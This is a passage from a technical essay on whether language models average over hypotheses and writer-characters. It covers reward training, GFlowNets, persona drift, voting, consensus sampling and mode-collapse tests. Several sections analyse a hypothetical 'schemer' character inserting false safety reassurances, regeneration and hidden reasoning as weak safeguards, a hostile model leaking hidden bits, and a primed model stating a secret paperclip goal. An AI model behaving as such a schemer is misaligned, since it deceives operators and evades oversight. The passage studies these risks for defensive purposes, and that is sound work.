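GX-Chen and colleagues change the target differently. Their method, MARA, gives every sufficiently good answer a reward that exactly offsets its low original probability. For the unusual valve plan, the extra reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and both working plans end up at 50%. In the test with the integers 1 and 2, many runs produced the two about equally often. On creative questions, a model of 1.7 billion parameters gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average with the forward-KL version of MARA and 4.0 with GRPO. It also scored higher on a separate reward network with MARA than with GRPO.

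An even spread over good answers is useful for brainstorming, but it is not a posterior. MARA treats each text as a separate answer. In the earlier example, if the one bearing report and the six wordings of the voltage report all counted as good, each would get one seventh of the probability. The bearing report's share would fall from 40% to 14% only because it has fewer wordings.

d'Aliberti and colleagues use replay. Their program stores the first correct example of each solution and keeps training the model on all the stored examples with equal weight. Averaged over the five domains, the smallest model they trained, with 0.5 billion parameters, raised its pass@8 by 90% compared with the RLVR algorithm Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times as many effective solutions. They also tried preserving variety with a stronger KL penalty. On average this lowered accuracy, although it worked better than replay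 in two domains where the original model was already varied. Replay's equal weights also ignore how plausible each solution was originally.

### Sampling reasoning from a posterior

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, introduced a method closer to Bayesian inference, in which a language model becomes a GFlowNet. Let *X* be a question, *Y* its answer and *Z* a chain of reasoning between them. The posterior over chains is

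$$p(Z \mid X, Y) \propto p(Z \mid X)\; p(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The original language model supplies both factors. Suppose 40% of its chains give the bearing as the cause and 60% give the voltage, and it assigns the answer "the pump will be damaged" a probability of 0.60 after a bearing chain and 0.02 after a voltage chain. If the pump was damaged, the products are 0.24 and 0.012, so the bearing gets 95% of the posterior. Sampling chains from this posterior directly is hard because the model writes from left to right and would have to choose the first word of *Z* based on an answer that comes later. Hu and colleagues use the product as the reward and train a copy of the model to write each chain with a probability proportional to it. The training data include the copy's current samples, samples drawn at other temperatures, and samples saved from earlier in training.

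When the answer to a new question is unknown, the trained model samples chains from the question alone, and averaging the answers over many chains approximates the posterior predictive. The hypotheses in this average are pieces of text, and their prior is how likely the original model is to write them, so the distinction between averaging over writers and averaging over theories of the world applies here too.

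Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for integers drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Ordinary reward training taught it to produce valid numbers but left some far more common than others. Once all its outputs are valid and earn the same reward, the expected gradient is zero, so training doesn't correct the imbalance. The model's divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37 nats before GFlowNet training and about 0.0001 nats after it.

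The method also improved predictions. With only 10 labeled examples, it was 10.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Hu and colleagues report a 63% improvement over both ordinary fine-tuning and reward training on arithmetic with 50 worked examples. These gains support averaging over several chains, but only the random-number test compares the model's probabilities with a known target.

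Later work applied the idea to rewards for reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' FlowRL learns a normalizing constant like a GFlowNet's Z and trains the model to match a target in which an answer's probability grows with its reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that because nobody can sample from the target, FlowRL still minimizes a reverse KL and so remains prone to mode-seeking.

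The objection holds when FlowRL trains only on its own samples. Its expected gradient is then proportional to that of the reverse KL, by the proof in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, and text written from left to right has only one trajectory per answer. But the objection concerns how FlowRL fits its target. FlowRL also replaces reward maximization with a broader target, which could reduce the narrowing that GX-Chen and colleagues describe even if the fit still misses rare modes.

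*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an alternative called DMPO, which works on a group of sampled answers to the same question. It computes the share each answer should have based on its reward and adds a loss for deviating from these shares. Although the paper presents this as an approximation of the forward KL, the loss is the squared difference between the shares, which stays small even when the model neglects an answer completely. Like other within-group methods, DMPO can't detect an answer that was never sampled.

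The shares also don't correspond to the model's real probabilities, because DMPO first averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.12 per token. DMPO computes shares of 50.5% and 49.5%, so the loss is almost zero if both earned the same reward. But the model writes the first answer about seven times (e²) as often as the second.

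DMPO nevertheless finds better solutions than GRPO. On optimization problems such as planning short routes, its solutions reached 43.9% of the reference quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it gained about 2% on mathematical reasoning. These scores don't measure whether the model assigns the right probabilities to competing answers.

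## How text generation settles on one character

Reward training narrows a language model, but even a model that averaged perfectly over writers would produce text that reads as if one of them had written all of it. Each next-token probability would be an average over many writers, but the model would still generate only one text at a time.

### Why averaging at every token amounts to one draw

Let *s* be the character who writes a text, for example an honest engineer or a *schemer*, who sounds helpful while pursuing hidden aims. The prompt gives each character a starting weight *p*(*s*). At each position *t*, the ideal model averages over the characters with their updated weights. By Bayes' rule, this average equals

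$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_s p(s)\, p(x_{\le t} \mid s)}{\sum_s p(s)\, p(x_{<t} \mid s)}$$

The numerator at one position is the denominator at the next. If we multiply the probabilities of all *n* tokens, everything cancels except the last numerator:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(s)\, p(x_{1:n} \mid s)$$

The right-hand side also describes a simpler procedure, in which we draw one character at the start and let that character write the whole text. Any given text is equally likely under both procedures.

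To choose a single action, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing the hidden variable first, which is simpler because it avoids computing the sum over its possible values. *R²A* (2026), which proposes a way to train personas, splits a model's behavior into selecting a persona and acting it out over a sequence of steps, but adds that a network doesn't need separate parts for the two. The equivalence likewise concerns only which texts a network produces, and a network can produce those texts without choosing a character internally.

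Perfect averaging at every token therefore does not remove *single-character risk*, the risk that one character determines the whole output, whatever its weight. The ε bound limits how often a schemer's texts appear, but a reader who acts on a single text may still be acting on one of them.

Because the weights on the possible characters are updated as the text is generated, sampling token by token amounts to drawing one character and keeping it throughout. If a schemer has a weight of 1% and needs five false safety checks in a report, it gets all five in one report in a hundred. If a character were drawn afresh for each check, it would get all five in only one report in ten billion.

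### A schemer with a weight of 1%

Suppose the schemer starts with a weight of 1% and the honest engineer with 99%. The schemer writes a reassuring sentence ("no need to inspect the bearing") with probability 0.6 each time, and the engineer with probability 0.2. Each reassuring sentence triples the schemer's odds, and any other sentence halves them. After five reassuring sentences, the odds are 243 to 99, which gives the schemer a weight of 71%.

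| Reassuring sentences out of five | Share of texts | Schemer's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 40.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 71% |

Averaged over all the texts, the schemer's weight is still 1%, because

$$\sum_x p(x)\, p(s \mid x) = \sum_x p(s)\, p(x \mid s) = p(s)$$

The martingale test checks this same requirement. As the texts get longer, the weights move toward the extremes, until the schemer has nearly all the weight in about 1% of texts and almost none in the rest.

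A more careful schemer would write exactly like the engineer until the crucial sentence. Its weight would stay at 1% until then, so the text would give no warning, and the schemer would still write the crucial sentence in 1% of texts.

The equivalence holds only at T = 1. If software always picked the more probable kind of sentence, this text would contain no reassuring sentences. It would contain only reassuring sentences if the prompt gave the schemer a starting weight above 75%.

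### When a model's own words count as evidence

Updating on earlier words is a correct way to infer who is writing, but it can go badly wrong when used to infer what is true, because the model may have produced those words at random. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

Suppose a model has learned from the records of technicians who inspected each pump and always replaced the faulty part. Nobody has inspected today's pump, so the theories have their usual weights of 50% for voltage dips, 45% for a worn bearing and 5% for a software fault. The model recommends replacing the bearing in 45% of its texts. In the records, technicians replaced the bearing only when it was worn, so once the text includes this recommendation, the bearing theory's weight rises to 100%. The model then predicts that the repair will work, even though the correct probability is still 45%.

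The remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact (here the fault), *a* the model's action and *o* what it observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning and intervention give different posteriors:

$$p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(\theta)\, p(a \mid \theta)\, p(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\qquad p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\, p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

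The notation do(*a*) means that *a* was set without knowledge of θ, so the factor *p*(*a* | θ) drops out and only the action's consequences count as evidence. If the pump stops again with a new bearing, the probability of the bearing theory falls to zero and that of voltage dips rises to 91%.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a model that imitates an expert at a five-armed gambling machine. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model conditions on its own pulls, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best by six and a failure to pay divides them by three, so the odds double even when the arm pays nothing.

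In one run of 20 rounds, the conditioning model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. It also ended on a wrong arm in another run, and found the best arm in the third. With interventions, the model was pulling the best arm at least four times out of five by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the result, but the arithmetic explains why it happens.

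To train a network to intervene correctly, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own action and penalize it for giving low probability to the expert's choice. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the network creates. They describe training from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem, because a record doesn't show what the expert would have done after a different action. Adding a model's output to its own training data reinforces its errors.

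The error is small if other observations reveal the hidden fact. With an inspection report in the prompt, both formulas give nearly the same answer.

If we applied the remedy to the question of who is writing, the schemer's own sentences would no longer raise its weight. A character would be drawn anew for each sentence, with a 1% chance of drawing the schemer unless the user's replies favored it. This would disrupt long plans, but the text might contradict itself whenever the character changed.

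### Simulators and the game of twenty questions

The idea that a language model plays characters predates ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* describes *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Janus. Earlier writers on AI safety had debated designs such as oracles, which answer questions, and Janus argued that GPT models fit none of them. Janus called a model trained to predict text a *simulator* and the characters in its texts *simulacra*. The simulator resembles a law of physics, which governs people and rocks without sharing anyone's goals. It can therefore produce a character with any aims, even aims opposed to the previous character's.

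Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object, then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A language model told to think of an object need not pick one. It can make each answer fit the earlier ones, so every object that fits remains possible. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue system likewise never commits to one character but keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

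They propose a test in which the user regenerates the model's reply several times. Suppose a kettle and a pump fit all the answers equally well when the user gives up and asks for the object. The model will name the kettle in about half the replies and the pump in the other half, whereas a person who had chosen the kettle would always name it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a shortened version of the game into a web application for teaching students how language models work.

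You can't tell the difference from a single game because, by the equivalence above, a perfect mixture of players who choose an object in advance would produce exactly the same transcripts. Similarly, 1% of the texts can come out as a schemer would write them even if no schemer exists in the network before a text begins.

Regenerating is also a limited safeguard. After five reassuring sentences, the schemer would write a regenerated sixth sentence 71% of the time, and a user would have to regenerate from the beginning to return the schemer's weight to 1%. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning text can have the same effect in current systems, so regenerating only the visible answer keeps whatever the hidden text has settled.

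### How post-training changes the mixture

Shanahan and colleagues discuss *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Developers then apply *post-training*, such as instruction tuning and reward training, so that the model plays one helpful character, the Assistant, by default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026) argue that the Assistant is still a simulated character. In their view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character it is.

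This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Suppose malicious programmers write such code 20 times as often as honest ones. Each example then favors a malicious Assistant by a factor of 20. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, honest programmers supply it too, and the factor is close to 1. In experiments, models trained with such requests didn't become broadly malicious. Unlike the updates within one text, a shift caused by training carries over to every later conversation.

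Marks and colleagues also show that a few words can be enough to make a model write as a scheming character. They began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI. Its visible answer was harmless. They consider it very unlikely that post-training rewarded the paperclip goal.

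Some behavior fits less well with the idea that a model settles on one character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely do this, so it doesn't look like the behavior of one character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model combined conflicting beliefs about the Assistant badly. That is possible, but an account that attributes such failures to the model portraying a character poorly is hard to refute. They also leave open whether a model could have goals that belong to no character.

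*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. No single writer in the training data had that combination of traits, so the character isn't a draw from the original mixture. Its values could be a patchwork that nobody intended.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on conversations from five collections. If a model's distribution matches that of human writers, human text should on average be as probable under the model as the model's own output. Base models came close to this, while post-trained models gave their own output much higher probability than human text. Equal averages don't prove that a model matches people, because a wrong distribution can also produce them.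 The large gap in the post-trained models is clearer evidence that they no longer match the mixture of human writers.

Kang and colleagues also explain a common complaint about simulated people, that two runs of a base model given the same few traits often add conflicting details. The mixture would produce this because many people fit a short description and each run draws a different one. Adding the new details to the prompt, or starting with a long life story, keeps later runs closer to one person.

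Post-trained models can still adopt many personas on request. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analyzed 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users and trained a classifier to identify which of 43 assigned personas had written each one. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. So the models had not collapsed into one voice, but the test doesn't measure how much weight they give to characters that nobody assigns.

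### Drift away from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly post-training holds a model to its default character. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each played up to 275 roles. They then subtracted the average activity for the other roles from the average for the Assistant, which gave a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how much the model is acting as the Assistant.

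They then ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case study, a drifting model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user.

If a model's own words locked it into a character, its earlier position should strongly influence its next one. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message. This is some evidence against strong lock-in, but it isn't conclusive, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

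A model that moves away from the Assistant character doesn't always give harmful answers. It moves about equally far along the axis when it plays an angel as when it plays a demon, but only the demon gives many harmful answers. Lu and colleagues still found a moderate correlation between distance from the Assistant and harmful answers on the next turn. When they limited how far the model's internal activity could move from the Assistant, harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous persona fell by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on ability tests. This makes the default character more stable, but it offers no protection if that character is itself a schemer.

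### Probabilities in place of text

The most direct remedy is to output a probability. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper either returns one or declines to answer, so it generates no text that could settle on one character. For tasks that need planning, they would write separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check the code's actions.

An ordinary language model's probability of "yes" is the average over reasoning chains only if the model hasn't already sampled its reasoning. In the earlier example with bearing and voltage chains, the probability after one chain is either 0.60 or 0.02, while the average over chains is 0.252.

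### Restarting and voting

Restarting for each question draws the character afresh, which disrupts long plans if no notes or earlier answers pass from one question to the next. It doesn't change the risk within each answer, and it doesn't help if the question itself favors the schemer or if training has made the schemer the default.

Another approach, called *self-consistency*, is to sample many answers and keep the most common one. The table shows how often a schemer's answer wins the vote if the schemer always gives one answer and all honest characters give the other.

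| Schemer's weight | One sample | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4 in 10 billion | Practically never |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |

Voting protects well against a rare schemer, but it suppresses every minority answer, including an honest one. If each sample predicts damage to the pump with probability 0.325, a vote of 11 samples predicts no damage 89% of the time, and a vote of 101 does so almost always. With more samples, voting approaches sampling whole answers at a temperature of zero. The share of samples that predict damage is a better estimate, because it approaches 0.325. Voting also needs answers that can match, which long texts rarely do.

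### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for longer outputs that combines *k* models, of which at least *s* are safe, without knowing which. In each round, a program picks a model at random and samples a text from it. It then computes the text's probability under every model and accepts the text with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

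If the program accepts nothing in *R* rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two honest models write plan A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and otherwise write plan B, while a third always writes a harmful plan C. With *s* = 2, the two lowest probabilities for A are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The average of all three is 1/3, so the program accepts A with probability 0.2 / (1/3) = 0.6, and it accepts B at the same rate. The two lowest probabilities for C are both zero, so the program never accepts it. A random choice among the models would produce C a third of the time.

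Let *U* be any set of harmful texts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$q(U) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}), \qquad q(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R$$

where *Z* is the probability of accepting a text in one round. In the example, *Z* is 0.4, so with five rounds the program abstains 7.8% of the time. If honest models wrote something harmful once in 10,000 texts, the risk with five rounds would be at most one in 2,000. The bound holds even if nobody can recognize a harmful text, as with a hidden message or a well-concealed flaw in code. More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker bound.

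With *s* = 1 and *R* = 1, the program outputs each text with probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns it. Cohen and colleagues' imitator chooses actions by the same rule, except that it asks for help where the program abstains.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy case because both honest sources used the same model and agreed completely. But the zero was still partly luck, since the formula predicts about 6% abstentions with four rounds.

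Honest language models may agree far less. Suppose two of them write the same report, except that at 20 places one uses the first of two synonyms 90% of the time and the other uses the second 90% of the time. Their *overlap*, the sum over all texts of the lower of their two probabilities, is 0.2 for a single choice of word but only about 0.000008 for the whole report. With a hostile third model, the program would need about 180,000 rounds to have a 50% chance of producing a report, and the bound on risk would grow by the same factor.

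*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. When the original program would abstain, the variant flips a coin and sometimes returns one of the rejected texts that the models agreed on most. The original proof doesn't cover texts returned this way.

Overlap is much higher for short answers. If two honest models put the risk of damage at 0.30 and 0.35, their overlap on a yes-or-no answer is 0.95. But for yes-or-no questions, operators can read the probabilities directly and use the median. If a third model reports 0, the median is 0.30, while the average falls to 0.22.

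The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per response, where *R* is the number of rounds. With four rounds, the limit is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit number from the image experiment would take at least 29 responses.

Consensus sampling also can't remove a risk that all the models share. If three identical models each give the schemer a weight of 1%, they assign the same probability to every text, so the program accepts the first text it samples. One text in a hundred then comes from the schemer, as with a single model.

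## How to test whether a network averages

Restarting, voting and consensus sampling all rely on a network's existing probabilities, so none of them can restore a hypothesis that training has removed. Detecting a missing hypothesis takes a separate test. The tests that are easiest to run use only the network's own samples, and they are the least likely to detect one.

### Why collapsed samplers get good scores

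If a network matches its target, all its importance weights, *w* = *R*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), equal *Z*, the total reward. The *effective sample size*, or ESS, measures how even the weights are. As a share of *n* samples, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

An ESS of 1 means all the weights are equal. An ESS of 0.1 means 1,000 samples are roughly as useful as 100 drawn from the target.

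The two theories in the earlier example have rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that builds only the first gives every sample a weight of 0.6. The table compares this network with a correct sampler and with one that builds both theories in the wrong proportions.

| Probabilities of the two theories | ESS | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

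The average weight estimates *Z*. For the collapsed sampler it is 0.6 instead of 1, but the true *Z* is usually unknown, and the ESS does not reveal the collapse. The sampler in the last row has the right average weight, but its low ESS shows that its proportions are wrong.

Xu proves that, in general, a missing mode doesn't lower the ESS, and wrong proportions among the modes a sampler reaches don't change the average weight. One of Xu's samplers reproduced only one of eight modes and missed 87% of the target, yet its ESS was between 0.98 and 1. In another experiment, comparing normalizing constants showed nothing missing from samplers that had misplaced up to 64% of the probability.

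A GFlowNet's trajectory balance loss has the same weakness because, as Choi and colleagues point out, its average is the mean squared difference between the log weights and the learned log *Z*.

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, call a high score of this kind a "fake ESS". They note that forward-KL training can also produce one if the network misses a mode that is missing from the training samples, so they report the ESS together with a measure of coverage.

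### Searching for missing modes

One could estimate *Z* independently, for instance with sequential Monte Carlo. In Xu's tests, this took 70% to 280% as much computation as training the sampler. If the estimate misses the same mode as the sampler, the two will also agree despite the error.

Xu proposes searching for the modes directly. The method starts from many random points and climbs from each to a nearby peak. It estimates the probability around each peak from the peak's height and curvature, then compares that estimate with the share of the sampler's outputs that fall there. The search took about 3% as much computation as training, and its estimate of the probability the sampler missed was off by 0.018 on one artificial target and by less than 0.002 on two others.

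The program also repeats the search with a quarter of the starting points and warns the user if the smaller search finds noticeably less. It cleared 16 of 60 test runs, and 15 of those 16 estimates were accurate. But if only one start in 10,000 leads to a particular mode, 1,000 starts will miss it 90% of the time. The smaller search will usually miss it too, so the program won't warn the user. On a physical model of 13 atoms with around 1,500 local energy minima, 6,000 starts found fewer than 450 of them.

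Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that nothing is missing. The climbing steps also require a target with smooth slopes, which theories written as graphs or sentences don't have.

### Exact answers and samples from the target

If a problem is small enough, a computer can list every hypothesis, calculate the posterior, and measure how much probability the network has misplaced. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues did this in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024), using a grid with nine high-reward regions. They withheld randomly chosen squares by never training on a trajectory that passed through them, then compared the network's distribution with the exact one. This tests whether a GFlowNet can infer the right probabilities for objects it has never trained on. Networks trained to balance single steps did slightly better at this than those trained with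 trajectory balance.

Listing every hypothesis also gives the true *Z*, which makes the loss on the network's own samples informative. Krichel and colleagues prove that, with *Z* known, the reverse KL is at most the square root of the average loss. For the collapsed sampler, the reverse KL and this square root are both 0.51.

Comparing a network's output with the exact answer reveals any error on the problem tested, but a network that succeeds on a small problem may not succeed on larger ones, as on the grids of Malek and colleagues.

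Experimenters who can't list every hypothesis may still be able to draw samples from the true target. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recommends averaging over these samples instead of the network's. Suppose the network builds the theory with reward 0.4 once in a million attempts. That theory almost certainly doesn't appear in 1,000 of the network's own samples, and the ESS looks perfect. It appears about 400 times in 1,000 samples from the target, with a weight of 400,000 each time. The *forward ESS*, calculated from these target samples, is about 0.000006.

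Outside artificial problems, the samples are hard to get. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) takes them from a Markov chain but warns that detecting collapse is hard where such chains fail. If the chain misses the same mode as the network, the test won't detect the collapse.

If a sampler doesn't provide probabilities, researchers can compare its samples with the target's using a statistical distance. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that every distance it examined could distinguish a collapsed distribution from a full one, though each depends on a choice the researcher makes. For example, one method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, and a poorly trained classifier can miss a real difference.

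Blessing and colleagues also propose a coverage score that is 0 if all samples come from one mode and 1 if they are spread evenly over a known list of modes. A correct pump sampler would score below 1 because the posterior weights are uneven (50%, 45% and 5%). They describe a different version for modes of unequal weight.

### Ranking the truth among the samples

When researchers draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data from it, that parameter is a sample from the exact posterior given the data. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) build a test on this in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For each simulated dataset, they have the sampler draw *L* parameters and count how many fall below the true one. This count is the true parameter's *rank*. If the sampler is correct, the true parameter and the samples come from the same distribution,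 so over many simulations each rank from 0 to *L* is equally common.

Suppose a pump's shaft sits a few millimeters to the left or right of center, with equal probability. The log records roughly how far it is from center, but not on which side. The posterior has two equal modes, one at a negative position and one at a positive position. The table shows the expected ranks over 1,000 simulated pumps, with nine samples each, for a correct sampler and two collapsed samplers that are accurate within each mode.

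| Sampler | Rank 0 | Each rank from 1 to 8 | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always samples the right side | 550 | 50 | 50 |
| Picks one side at random for each log | 300 | 50 | 300 |

When the shaft is on the left, all nine samples from the right are above it, so 500 simulations have rank 0. The other 500 are spread evenly over the ten ranks. The sampler in the last row chooses each side equally often overall, but its nine samples in each simulation are always on the same side. Its ranks therefore cluster at both ends, a pattern that Talts and colleagues associate with posteriors that are too narrow.

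The test normally requires repeating a slow calculation for every simulated data set, but an amortized network handles each one in a quick pass. Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear regression and found that a standard variational method badly misestimated the slope.

The test can still miss collapse if it ranks the wrong quantity. If we rank the shaft's distance from center instead of its position, all three samplers produce about 100 of each rank, because the collapsed ones get the distance right. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the test's sensitivity depends on the choice of quantity. A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior can also pass, because the true parameter and the samples all come from the prior.

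The result is also an average over data sets. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior, so researchers can't expect uniform ranks for each parameter value separately. A network could therefore pass overall but fail on the one log the operators care about. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the test to check inference given the observed data, and try it on an amortized network for neuroscience.

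### Distances to a random point

Ranking requires a single number, but many hypotheses have hundreds of parameters. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues use distances instead in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023). For each simulated data set, they choose a reference point and calculate the fraction of the network's samples that lie closer to it than the true parameters do. For a correct network, this fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many simulations.

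With a reference point far to the left, a sampler that always puts the shaft on the right fails. In half of the simulations the shaft is on the left, closer to the reference point than any sample, so the fraction is 0. With a reference point at the center, distance again measures only how far the shaft is from the center, and the sampler passes. The test therefore needs many reference points.

Lemos and colleagues prove that a network has the correct posterior if it passes the test for every way of choosing reference points. The proof assumes that the network gives some probability to every region where the posterior does. A network that has completely dropped a mode violates this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the test may still detect the problem.

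It also matters whether the reference points depend on the data. In one experiment, a network that simply returned the prior passed when the points were chosen without looking at the data, but failed when they depended on it. Checks based on the smallest credible regions, like those of Hermans and colleagues, can't detect that a network is just returning the prior.

The method scales well. In reconstructing the image of a distant galaxy, a problem with 256 unknowns, 500 simulations were enough to distinguish an exact sampler from a slightly biased one. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) uses the same test and summarizes the result as one number, the average gap between a network's stated coverage and its actual coverage.

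### How many samples a rare hypothesis needs

If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1%, a correct sampler returns it at least once in *n* independent draws with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability reaches 95% at 299 draws, so a correct sampler would miss the hypothesis in that many draws only 5% of the time. For a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.1%, reaching 95% takes 2,995 draws.

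Checking a hypothesis's weight takes more draws than checking whether it appears at all. After 2,500 draws, the standard error for a weight of 1% is still about 0.2 percentage points. Both checks work only for hypotheses that someone has thought to look for.

Calibration tests can miss such a hypothesis. Suppose a sampler never samples a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1%, and whenever that hypothesis is true, the quantity being ranked is lower than every sample. Out of 1,000 simulations with ten possible ranks, about 109 have rank 0, and each other rank has about 99. Chance typically moves each count by nine or ten, so the excess at rank 0 looks like ordinary variation. With 10,000 simulations, the excess is about three times the typical variation.

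A more targeted test relies on the fact that the exact posterior, averaged over simulated data sets, equals the prior. Talts and colleagues base their method on the same fact. If the lost theory has a prior probability of 1%, a correct sampler should return it about 90 times in the same 1,000 simulations with nine samples each, but the collapsed sampler never returns it.

### Checking a predictor's average

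For a network that outputs probabilities, researchers can compare its answer with an explicit average over listed hypotheses, which is 0.325 for the pump.

A predictor can give the right answer to one question with the wrong weights. One that gave voltage dips a weight of 47%, the worn bearing 53% and the software fault 0% would also output 0.325. Operators could detect the error by asking about something that only the software theory predicts, such as whether an error code will appear. The correct probability might be 0.05, but this predictor would output 0. A good test needs questions on which the theories disagree, and at least as many questions as there are weights to determine.

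If there are too many hypotheses to list, one can compare the predictor's output with an average over sampled hypotheses, which is how Mittal and colleagues approximate the posterior predictive. Agreement is good evidence of averaging only if the sampler has passed its own tests, because a sampler and a predictor trained on the same data may both have missed the same hypothesis.

The law of total probability provides a check that requires no reference posterior. If a predictor's direct estimate of the risk differs from the one calculated by averaging over whether the bearing is worn, the predictor is not coherent. As with the martingale test, passing proves much less than failing, because a predictor can leave a theory out of its average and still be coherent.

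### What carries over to language models

Nobody knows the true posterior over the theories a language model might express, so most of these tests apply only to artificial problems. Researchers can put simulated data in a prompt and compare the model's answers with exact inference, as in the coin-flip experiments. They can also calculate importance weights, because a language model gives an exact probability for each text it writes, but the ESS can still be high when the samples miss a mode. Researchers can test whether a model's answers obey the law of total probability on any question.

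Ordinary calibration tests also apply to these networks. They check, for example, whether events that a model gave a probability of 10% happened about 10% of the time. This works for events that recur, such as pump failures, but it can't check a probability of 1% for a theory of how the world works, because we can observe only one world, in which the theory is either true or false.

For problems with many correct answers, a checking program can show which ones a model finds. Simple counts can mislead, however. d'Aliberti and colleagues give the expected number of different correct solutions in *K* attempts as

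$$\mathbb{E}[D_K] = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$$

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer and *q*₍*c*₎ is solution *c*'s share of the correct answers. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts find 1.14 solutions on average. If training makes the model always right but gives one solution a share of 90%, eight attempts find 1.57. The count has risen, although the chance that two correct answers differ has fallen from 50% to 18%. Even their diversity measure, which corrects for accuracy, shows only how evenly the answers are spread, because these problems have no correct weights to compare with.

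### Planting hypotheses with known weights

Researchers can set the correct weights by controlling the training data. Suppose they generate 100,000 reports about an invented machine and train a language model on them. The honest engineer writes 99% of the reports and the schemer writes 1%. As before, each sentence is reassuring with probability 0.2 if the engineer writes it and 0.6 if the schemer does. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that the next sentence is reassuring. The table compares this probability with the answers of two faulty models.

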